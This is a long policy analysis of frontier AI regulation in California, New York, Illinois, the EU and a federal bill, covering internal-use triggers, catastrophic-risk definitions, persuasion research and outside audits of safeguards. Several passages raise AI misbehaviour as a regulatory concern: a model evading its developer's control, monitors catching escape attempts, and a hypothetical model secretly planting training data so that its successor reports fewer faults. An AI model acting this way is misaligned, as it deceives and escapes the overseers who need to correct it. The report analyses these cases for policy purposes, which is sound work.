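In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose under stated conditions. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation use them. The proposal would move the checkpoint from release into training. It would also require developers to justify continuing, whereas most frameworks require action only if a test finds something alarming.

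A rule that applied during training would have to specify when the developer must make its safety case. For a run of 4 × 10^26 operations, for example, the rule could require one at 10^26 and another at 2 × 10^26. The run would be only half finished at the second point, so testing the current model would not be enough. The developer would also have to predict what the rest of the training would add, and the evidence for such predictions is weaker than the evidence about a finished model.

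A developer can more easily argue that it has contained the model. It could show that the model has no route to outside networks, that staff can stop the run, and that monitors would notice an escape attempt. This argument depends less on guessing the model's abilities and more directly addresses the failures behind the July incidents.

### Government access before release

In April 2026, Anthropic gave restricted access to Mythos, a model that it said could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. CSIS reports that the White House then briefly considered making government review a condition of release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of models being "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

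The executive order that followed in June is much weaker. It sets up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to a model before deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests frontier models, also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

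This gives the government more time than a report published on release day. But the order's scheme is voluntary, and both arrangements make public release the deadline for testing. In the invented calendar, a company could meet that deadline by giving the government access in August, after five months of internal use. Testing in August could still keep a dangerous model from reaching customers, but it would be too late to prevent an accident during internal use in April.

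### The case for keeping release as a trigger

Release has the advantage that anyone can see it. When a company puts a model on sale, a regulator, journalist or competitor can check whether the required report is on its website. Internal use, however, grows gradually. Five researchers may try a new model one afternoon, 500 engineers may use it a month later, and thousands of copies may be running unattended within a few months. An outsider cannot tell when this use became "extensive" without seeing the company's records.

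A release duty is also easier to enforce than a duty on internal use. A prosecutor needs only two dates to prove that a company published its report late. Proving that the company began extensive internal use without a proper review requires internal documents and an argument about what the company's own framework means. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework, so the provisions on internal use have force, but few actions would clearly violate a vaguely worded commitment.

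Duties that apply only at release also avoid burdening research. Developers run many experiments that never become products. Requiring a public report or official approval for each would slow their work and expose trade secrets, but it would do little to prevent misuse by outsiders, the risk that shaped the early frameworks, because outsiders cannot access the experiments.

These are good reasons to keep a duty at release, but weaker reasons to rely on it alone. Quarterly reports are due on a fixed schedule, so regulators do not have to detect when internal use begins, and keeping the reports confidential protects most trade secrets. The main weakness of quarterly reporting is delay. A model that staff start using the day after one report may not appear in another for three months. A shorter deadline for the first use of an unusually capable model would reduce the delay, but it would bring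 back the problem of defining a triggering event.

The defence of release-based duties is stronger against a requirement that developers get permission before they continue training. Such a rule could delay many harmless projects to catch a few dangerous ones, and regulators would have to judge technical evidence that even developers find hard to interpret. Requiring developers to contain models during training and testing is a more modest option, and it does not require predicting exactly what a model will be able to do.

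### How hard it would be to change

The first test for lock-in is whether a better alternative is available, and for internal use one is. The federal bill contains several of the necessary improvements, including coverage of all internal use and incident reporting that does not depend on injury. The better alternative for training is less clear. Legislators could consider OpenAI's proposal, but it may be too early to say what evidence should be enough to let a training run continue.

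The second test is whether adoption makes the release trigger more attractive, which it probably does to some degree. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to adopt the same "core regulatory template". A developer can prepare much the same release report for all three states, and California and New York both accept a system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a model. A fourth state that copied the requirement would add little work. But wider adoption also reduces the work of preparing internal-use summaries, an alternative to a pure release trigger, because a developer that writes one for California can send much of it to New York.

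Developers are the most likely to lose from earlier duties, through delay, legal exposure and loss of secrecy, and their trade groups can put pressure on the legislators who decide. The Assembly committee recorded opposition to SB 53 from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, while TechNet and two other business groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported the bill. The industry was therefore divided even before the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's proposal suggests that some resistance has weakened since, but this is limited evidence because supporting a proposal is easier than complying with a law.

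It is doubtful that later rules apply duties at release because the early frameworks did. Long before the first AI safety framework, European product law imposed duties when a product went on the market, so drafters might have chosen release even if Anthropic and OpenAI had begun with a different design. But the drafters did not work independently. CSIS attributes the similarity of the later rules to overlapping groups of companies, academics and civil society organisations. This overlap makes it hard to tell whether the early frameworks influenced the drafters or most of them would have chosen release anyway.

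California could amend SB 53 in a few lines by defining internal use to include testing and deleting the words that limit loss-of-control reports to cases of death or injury. Extending the law to companies without a frontier model would be a larger change, because it would mean rewriting most of the law's duties.

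## Weapons-centred definitions of catastrophic risk

Most duties in the frontier AI laws, from writing a framework to reporting on a new model, depend on how "catastrophic risk" is defined. A developer can usually ignore a danger outside the definition without breaking these laws.

Under the American definitions, a risk is catastrophic only if it comes from a listed cause and meets a minimum for casualties or damage. Every list includes weapons and cyberattacks, but none includes manipulation.

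### How the definition changed

An early version of California's SB 1047, like the companies' early frameworks, focused on what a model can do. It referred to "hazardous capabilities", which the California Senate Judiciary Committee described as abilities that could enable certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. These harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human.

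The version that Governor Newsom vetoed defined "critical harms" instead. It listed much the same causes, but Inside Global Tech notes that it also covered other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. This catch-all could have covered unforeseen dangers, but would have left developers less sure what to test for.

SB 53 has no catch-all provision. In mid-2025, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill set the minimum harm at death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The final law lowered the first figure to 50. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 41 would be large enough.

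The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things, as set out in AGORA's copy of the statute:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition. *S. 8828* adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. The federal FRONTIER Act bill has the same exception and makes some changes to the causes.

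| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | FRONTIER Act bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Creating or using CBRN weapons | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons | Help with CBRN or cyber weapons that is not publicly available |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, if the model conducts or instructs them | On any target, without meaningful human oversight | Same as the states |
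| Other serious crimes | Without human supervision | Without meaningful human oversight | Same as the states |
| Loss of control | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Unlisted causes | Harms of comparable severity | None | None |
| People harmed | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Same as the states |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | Same as the states |

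The definition became narrower in some ways and broader in others. CSIS says it became narrower and more targeted overall, but also notes that SB 53 was the first of these bills to add loss of control.

The state definition is narrower than the company frameworks on two points. METR describes the usual cyber concern in those frameworks as a model that helps malicious people automate or improve their attacks. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to plan an attack that shuts down a power grid, with gang members approving each step. Many company frameworks would treat the model's help as a serious risk. SB 1047 would probably have covered it too, because the model gave instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. The three state laws probably do not cover it, because humans directed the attack. The federal bill might cover it as help with a "cyber weapon", which the bill does not define.

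The other omission is automated AI research, which none of the American definitions lists even though it is one of the three most common concerns in METR's comparison. A model that greatly speeds up AI development therefore matters under these laws only if it also leads to something they do list, such as a loss of control.

All four current American texts also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so a lawful military operation that relied on a frontier model would not count even if it killed thousands of people.

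### Manipulation in Europe and in company frameworks

The European code covers similar dangers and adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Its risk tiers apply to manipulation too, so signatories must decide how capable of manipulation a model has to be to reach each tier.

The EU's standard for a "serious incident" is much lower than the American harm floors. According to CSIS, one death can be enough, as can serious harm to the environment or a violation of fundamental rights. The European standard determines which incidents a developer reports, while the American one also limits which risks the developer's framework must address. Still, the EU standard shows that a definition can include harms that are hard to measure in deaths or dollars.

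OpenAI tracked persuasion in its 2023 framework but stopped tracking it in 2025, the same year Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. By December 2025, NVIDIA was the only other developer among the twelve in METR's comparison to list persuasion or manipulation.

California's SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a developer can leave out manipulation. A developer can also include it voluntarily, but a court might decide that the manipulation section was not legally part of the framework and that the state could not enforce it. A company worried about fines might prefer to put its promises about manipulation in a separate document.

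### Four cases under the federal bill

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill gives different results for four invented cases.

If a model helps a small group make a biological weapon and a single release kills 60 people, the death toll exceeds the 50-person threshold, and help with a biological weapon is a listed cause. The main uncertainty is whether the help was "publicly available". If the group could have found the same instructions in a textbook, the case falls outside the definition.

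The outcome is less clear if a rival company's free model would have given the same help. The developer could argue that the help was already public. A separate exclusion in the bill suggests otherwise, because it covers only information available from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. If courts accepted the developer's argument, each dangerous release would make it easier to exclude the next. California's test of "expert-level" help avoids this problem.

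**A persuasion campaign changes an election.** A political group uses a model to hold private conversations with millions of voters, and its candidate wins narrowly. This case meets neither part of the definition, because persuasion is not a listed cause and a lost election is neither a casualty nor a loss of property. If the model had started the campaign after evading its developer's control, the cause would be a listed one, but the case would still fall outside the definition because the harm would be the same.

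**Thousands of thefts total $1.5 billion.** An AI agent steals $50,000 from each of 30,000 people by pretending to be their bank. Theft by false pretence is a listed crime, provided nobody was meaningfully supervising the agent, and the total exceeds $1 billion. But the damage has to come from a single incident, and the bill does not define "incident".

The operation passes the floor after 20,000 thefts if they all count as one incident, but no theft comes close if each is counted separately. A court might treat the thefts as one incident if one agent committed them all in a weekend. That reading would be harder to accept if hundreds of unconnected criminals had used the same model over a year, although the victims would have lost just as much.

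**A model tampers with its successor.** A company uses a model to prepare training data, and the model secretly adds examples that make the next model less likely to report faults. This causes no immediate harm but could still be a catastrophic risk, because the definition covers a foreseeable risk of future harm as well as harm that has happened. The developer would have to foresee a realistic way for the altered successor to cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

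Even without such a prediction, the bill would require an incident report if secret tampering counts as loss of control, which is debatable. Under the states' narrower incident categories, the developer would have to report the tampering only if it met the test for deceptive behaviour. In every jurisdiction, someone would also have to discover the tampering before it could be reported.

The federal definition covers the pathogen well and probably covers the tampering. It is hard to apply to harm spread over many victims, and it does not cover political manipulation.

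### How persuasive AI has become

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on whether manipulation belongs on the list. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

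The AI beat every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Forty-three of them later trained with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The training did not significantly improve their results, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

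The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

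The fourth experiment tested behaviour. After talking to an AI or a professional canvasser, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

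These results make it plausible that AI could influence an election, but they do not show that it would. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers did not measure how anyone voted. If a candidate led by 100,000 votes and one conversation in every 100 (an invented rate) made a voter switch to the rival by polling day, reversing the result would take about 5 million conversations, or more than a million hours at 14 minutes each. AI could supply those hours far more easily than a campaign could hire canvassers, but it would still need 5 million people willing to talk.

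Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether several conversations with the same person would have a larger or more lasting effect. Their results are a good reason to keep testing models for persuasion, but there is much weaker evidence that persuasion belongs in the same legal category as a biological attack.

### Reasons for keeping the list short

Most of the duties apply before any harm occurs, when a developer has to judge what its model could do. Supporters of a narrow list can point out that deaths and dollars are easy to count, but they can be counted only after the harm. Before then, a model's ability to persuade is easier to test than its ability to help build weapons. Researchers can measure how far a model changes people's opinions and compare the result with a control group, but they can't let volunteers build a biological weapon to see whether the model helps.

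It is harder to decide how much persuasion is harmful, because a conversation that changes someone's mind may have misled them or taught them something. Hackenburg and colleagues note that persuasive AI could leave people better informed and help small charities compete with richer ones. These measurement problems justify caution about setting a legal threshold for manipulation, but they are a weak reason not to test for it.

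A short list of causes may also be easier to agree on. All the American bills that CSIS compared cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control, so legislators could build on common ground. SB 1047 may have failed for reasons other than the breadth of its definition. In the passage of his veto message that CSIS quotes, Newsom objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, and the bill also contained controversial duties such as the shutdown requirement. Legislators then added loss of control to SB 53, and the longer list did not stop Newsom from signing it.

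Free-speech law is a stronger reason to leave out manipulation. The First Amendment strongly protects political persuasion, and officials could abuse a power to decide which persuasion is harmful. A vague definition of harm would make that abuse easier. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Guide to SB 1047* imagines Newsom trying to use the bill to shut down Grok, xAI's model, as a threat to democracy, but thinks he would fail because the bill specified mass casualties, weapons of mass destruction or $500 million in damage.

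A law could require developers to test for manipulation and publish the results without restricting what their models say. Such a law would be easier to defend than a ban, though courts also apply the First Amendment to laws that force companies to make statements. Free speech cannot justify the other gaps, because covering human-directed cyberattacks or counting thousands of thefts together would not require a judgment about political speech.

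Finally, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the dangers in SB 53 with more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy. Discrimination and privacy already have their own laws and regulators, so leaving them out of a frontier AI statute avoids duplication. But the legislature included murder and theft in SB 53 even though both were already illegal. Criminal law mainly punishes people after the event, while a frontier AI law makes developers look for the danger in advance.

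Existing law offers even less protection against political manipulation, because much of that manipulation is legal. An honest, well-funded AI campaign that changed an election might break no law. People would disagree about whether this is a gap in the law or ordinary politics, which is one reason legislators may prefer not to settle the matter in an AI safety statute.

### Whether the list steers research

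A legal list of risks could affect research as well as compliance. If developers must assess certain risks, they have a reason to pay for tests of those risks. Researchers then improve the tests, and auditors learn to use them. A risk left off the list attracts less money, so its tests stay crude, and legislators can later say it is too hard to measure. This would be a form of increasing returns, because each new test for a listed risk would make it easier to keep the same list.

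The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Companies were testing whether their models could help with biological weapons before any of these laws passed, so the laws cannot explain why that work began. Including a risk on the list also does not guarantee that companies test for it thoroughly. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven developers reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

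The persuasion study is a single counterexample. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, paid for a large study of a risk that no American frontier law lists, so public money can support work that American compliance budgets might neglect. Private funders may not do the same, and a company that no longer tracks persuasion has less reason to build tests for it.

A better check would compare spending on tests for listed and unlisted risks before and after SB 53 took effect. If developers' spending on persuasion tests fell in the United States but not among signatories of the European code, that would be fairly strong evidence that the list influences research. If spending changed similarly in both places, the cause would more likely be something else, such as a shift in researchers' concerns.

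### Amending the definition

The definition is easier to amend than the laws' focus on frontier models, because most of the duties already refer to the definition. A legislature could add manipulation as a fourth cause in one line, and developers would then have to cover it in their frameworks and reports. The minimum level of harm would also need to change, since casualties and property damage don't measure harm to an election. The number of people a campaign reached would be simple to count, but using it would treat popular campaigns as dangerous.

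Other amendments would be simpler. Replacing "a single incident" with "one or more related incidents within twelve months" would cover many cases where a model steals small amounts from large numbers of people. Removing the human-oversight condition for cyberattacks, and including attacks that a model helps people carry out, would cover a gang that uses a model to shut down a power grid. California's annual official review does not cover this definition, so proposals to change it would have to come from elsewhere.

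The omission of manipulation is a poor test of lock-in because legislators have a reason unrelated to lock-in to leave it out. The gaps for human-directed cyberattacks and scattered thefts are better tests because they are easy to close and raise few free-speech problems. The federal bill already partly addresses the cyberattack gap. If legislators understood both gaps and still left them open for years, it would be harder to credit the definition's survival to its merits.

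## Who decides whether safety measures are adequate

A legal definition of catastrophic risk identifies the dangers a developer should consider, but someone still has to decide whether its safeguards against them are adequate. Developers made that decision under the early company frameworks, and they still do in California, New York and Illinois, although outsiders are starting to check more of their work.

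### Publishing a framework, following it and having a good one

A law can require a developer to publish a safety framework, to follow it, and to make it adequate to the danger. A developer can meet the first two requirements without meeting the third. Suppose a company's framework promises stronger safeguards once novices using its model can complete 90 percent of the steps in making a known pathogen. In tests they complete 80 percent, so the company releases the model with its ordinary safeguards. The company has published a framework and followed it, but the framework's adequacy depends on whether 90 percent was a sensible threshold, which the company chose itself.

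SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, listed in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. One topic is how the developer reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before deploying a model. The developer conducts this review itself, and the statute sets no minimum result for it.

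The framework must likewise cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the report at release must state how far these evaluators were involved. Neither provision requires a minimum, so a developer that used no outside evaluators may still comply.

California law prohibits developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General could sue a developer that called its safeguards strong when its own staff had concluded otherwise. But a developer with weak safeguards can comply with this rule by describing them accurately.

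| | Publish a framework | Follow it | Have an adequate one |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Yes | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, with an annual audit | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Under the code | Under the code | Yes, in broad terms |
| FRONTIER Act bill, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, with an annual audit | Partly |

### Anthropic's version 3.0

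A duty to follow its own framework constrains a company less if the company can rewrite that framework. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's original promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans for future safeguards, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports about the company's models.

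The old promise was not absolute either. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, points to a footnote in version 2.1 that allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed or nearly passed a dangerous threshold without adequate protection. That exception applied only if a rival acted unsafely, but version 3.0 requires only a close race.

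SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. If a developer makes a "material modification" to the framework it maintains under that law, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so a change made on 24 February would have to be published and justified by 26 March. The law does not define the term, as DLA Piper (2025) notes, but dropping the same promise from that framework would surely count.

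Nobody has to approve the change, and the developer does not have to give advance notice or show that the new version is as safe as the old one. "Our competitors are close behind" would count as a justification. The deadline also allows a developer to drop its promise on 1 March, start a training run the next day that the old framework would have ruled out, and tell the public on 31 March. The Attorney General might argue that the published framework still bound the company, or that leaving the old text online was misleading, but the statute does not settle either question.

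These rules cover only the framework that the law requires. A company that puts its promise to pause in a separate voluntary policy can drop the promise without triggering the 30-day duty.

Enforcing frameworks without setting a minimum standard may discourage ambitious ones. A developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking a promise to pause, but not for declining to make one. The fine is small, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it, but company lawyers may still prefer vague commitments. The reported reason for Anthropic's change was competition, not the statute.

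### The claim that no law requires adequacy

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claimed that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its commitments in the previous two years, with no external standard to prevent it.

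The claim is right about the three state laws. California's legislature came closest in its findings, where it wrote that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, according to AGORA's copy of SB 53, but it did not make this a duty. New York's bill originally banned the release of unreasonably risky models, but the ban was removed by amendment.

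In the EU, the European Commission also has a say in whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity. Under Article 93, the Commission can request further safeguards, or restrict or recall a model. The Article 55 duties are vague, but a developer cannot meet them simply by following its own weak framework.

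American courts can also judge whether safety measures were adequate. Under negligence law, a court can decide after an accident whether a company took reasonable precautions, and both SB 53 and SB 315 leave other legal duties in place. But that ruling usually comes after somebody has been hurt, and a plaintiff would have to prove that the model caused the harm.

Officials had also begun judging the adequacy of safety measures without a statute. In June, according to ARI, they in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 temporarily, using criteria that ARI describes as unspecified. A developer in that position does not know what would satisfy the government.

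### Compliance audits in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone furthest among the states in requiring outside review. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the framework and reporting rules. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts these audits with the self-reported compliance that earlier laws rely on.

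The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. In the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor must state in its report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

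The invented company would pass its audit because its release decision is consistent with its published threshold of 90 percent and its test result of 80 percent. The auditor might think the threshold is far too high, but the Act does not require an opinion on that.

One part of the audit goes beyond checking whether the developer kept its promises. The report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power. An auditor could therefore criticise a company whose safety chief could not delay a release. The auditor would be judging the quality of the company's procedures, but not how much danger remains.

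California has so far chosen voluntary assessment. Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law sets up a "voluntary flexible framework" for independent verification organizations from 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The same day he signed AB 1405, which, according to CIO Dive, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The registry is due by January 2029, when unregistered people will also be barred from conducting the audits the bill covers, according to a summary on CalMatters. The two laws regulate those who assess AI systems but do not require developers to hire them.

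The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed the version of the bill before the committee in July, which separated compliance from adequacy. It had a minimum standard for whether a system met state law, and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded it. Criteria for the advanced standard included whether safeguards were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate given a system's purpose, its likely misuse and the people affected. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself have made a company liable.

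### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The federal proposals would require some outside assessment of adequacy. Under a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, independent verification organizations would have checked twice a year that large developers obeyed the law and assessed whether their safeguards were adequate (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act bill separates these jobs. The annual audit would cover compliance, while a very large developer's verification organization would continuously assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". If the invented company were large enough, the compliance auditor would compare the 80 percent result with the 90 percent threshold, while the verification organization could say the threshold should have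 been 50.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* defines the standard as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cause $500 billion in harm, counting lives as well as property. The model would meet the standard if the chance of catastrophe were below 4 percent, because 4 percent of $500 billion is $20 billion.

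At a 1 percent chance, the expected harm is $5 billion and the model passes easily. If a $100 million safeguard would cut the chance to 0.1 percent, it would reduce the expected harm by $4.5 billion, 45 times its cost. On a literal reading, the developer still would not have to add it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A court deciding a negligence case would be more likely to compare the cost of the safeguard with the harm it would prevent.

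The standard also allows more risk from more valuable models. A model worth $200 billion would pass if the chance of catastrophe were below 40 percent. Its benefits might go mainly to the developer and its customers, while many other people would share the risk.

The decision would also depend heavily on estimates that nobody can make precisely. Two assessors who put the chance of catastrophe for the $20 billion model at 0.5 percent and 5 percent would calculate expected harms of $2.5 billion and $25 billion, and reach opposite conclusions. The developer would probably know most about the benefits and have good reason to be optimistic about them. The comparison is also uneven, because it seems to count every anticipated benefit but only the risks that meet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. For example, a model's ability to manipulate voters would not count against it.

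Still, a test that weighs risks against benefits has advantages over a demand for absolute safety, which no useful model could meet. Withholding a model that speeds up medical research has drawbacks too. The bill would also let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security make rules for verification organizations, and those rules could specify how to estimate benefits or treat uncertainty. A better definition might also require developers to adopt any safeguard whose burden was small compared with the harm it prevented.

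The consequences of a poor assessment are less clear. A verification organization would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then consider an emergency order. Trahan's office describes no automatic penalty for safeguards that fall short without creating an imminent danger. The bill could also secure adequacy through the minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would set for frameworks, though these could be demanding or just a list of headings. Either way, ARI's statement that no proposal required adequacy was too sweeping, though the bill as introduced only partly meets ARI's demand.

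ARI would have the government judge whether safety measures are adequate. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* distinguishes compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. Accredited private bodies could eventually help with compliance assurance. ARI would never delegate adequacy assurance, because findings about adequacy also shape what the next standards should require.

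Once a federal minimum exists, checking a framework against it becomes partly another compliance exercise, and the hardest judgment is where to set the minimum. ARI proposes that the regulator review the standards periodically but never accept a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle. This would prevent a repeat of Anthropic's retreat by requiring developers to keep stopping conditions in their frameworks, but it could also create its own lock-in if regulators set an early margin too high.

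### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Developers have offered to accept more outside scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for others. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

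An evaluator embedded in a company could see more than an annual auditor does. The evaluator might learn within weeks that staff had overruled a warning, before anyone had altered the records or released the model. But access alone does not give the evaluator power to stop anything, and an evaluator who depends on the company for office space and building access may hesitate to criticise it.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

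State law could make such promises partly enforceable. If a developer promised in its SB 53 framework to host embedded evaluators and then shut them out, California could seek a penalty for violating the framework. The developer could still remove the promise later and publish its reasons within 30 days.

### The case for leaving the judgment with developers

Developers know their models best because they have the training records, the unreleased versions and the staff who understand how the safeguards work. Ayobami, who favours binding regulation, accepts that developers are currently better placed than regulators to evaluate their models and that regulators would have to rely heavily on developers' expertise. An official who demanded the wrong test could waste the time of the people best able to find the real problem.

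The science is also unsettled. In a March 2024 passage that the California committee quotes, Anthropic argued that some form of third-party testing would eventually be legally required, but that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". It wanted industry, government and academics to try out a system first. A premature legal standard could make developers keep running tests that no longer measured anything important, much as reactor criteria directed attention to the hazards of water-cooled plants.

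By June 2026, the company's position had changed. Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for the power to block or reverse the release of models that failed. This is consistent with the retreat in version 3.0, because a company that will not pause alone while its rivals continue can still want a rule that makes them all pause.

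The argument for trusting developers' judgment supports giving them a large role in writing standards and running tests, but not the final say. A developer that finds its own safeguards inadequate may lose months of sales to a competitor. This incentive makes self-assessment the weakest part of the 2023–2024 design, and deferring to developers' expertise keeps that part in place. Outsiders can also lack independence or make mistakes, but they do not usually lose revenue when a release is late.

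Unsettled science makes the developer's own conclusions less reliable too. Ayobami points out that Meta's framework required safeguards only when a model had every capability needed for a threat, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act when it had only some of them. Similar models could therefore have different safeguards because their developers chose different rules. Disagreement among experts may justify a cautious standard or frequent revision, but it does not make each company's choice correct.

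Bank regulation offers a way to share the decision between regulators and companies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed the scenarios they used to test whether they could survive a downturn. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve set common scenarios, but banks could still use their own models to estimate their losses. An AI regulator could specify a common threat, such as a novice with a month and a basic laboratory, and let each developer choose how to test for it. This would be harder for AI regulators because they have fewer past disasters to build scenarios from, and none involving the most capable models.

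### Whether developer judgment is the easiest feature to change

Letting developers alone check their own work is probably the least locked in of the four features. Illinois added a subsection on audits without rewriting the rest of the law, keeping California's ten framework topics almost word for word. By contrast, New York and Illinois both copied California's focus on large models and its list of catastrophic causes without significant change. Some of the companies with the most to lose from outside checks have also asked for them, although the tech trade associations that opposed SB 813 have not.

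The developer's final say over adequacy has proved more durable. New York's legislature removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases, Illinois limited its auditors mostly to checking compliance, and California's new assessments are voluntary. To replace that final say, a legislature has to choose a standard, find people able to apply it, and give someone the power to reject a company's judgment. The difficulty of agreeing on that standard may do more than existing commitments to keep the decision with developers.

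Compliance audits could reveal weak thresholds, but favourable reports could also reduce the pressure for stronger rules, especially once a market for auditors has developed. The first Illinois reports, due after audits begin in 2028, will offer some evidence. If they show developers faithfully following undemanding frameworks and legislators do not respond, developers' final say over whether their safety measures are adequate will look much harder to remove than it does now.

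## Auditors, standards bodies and compliance staff as interested parties

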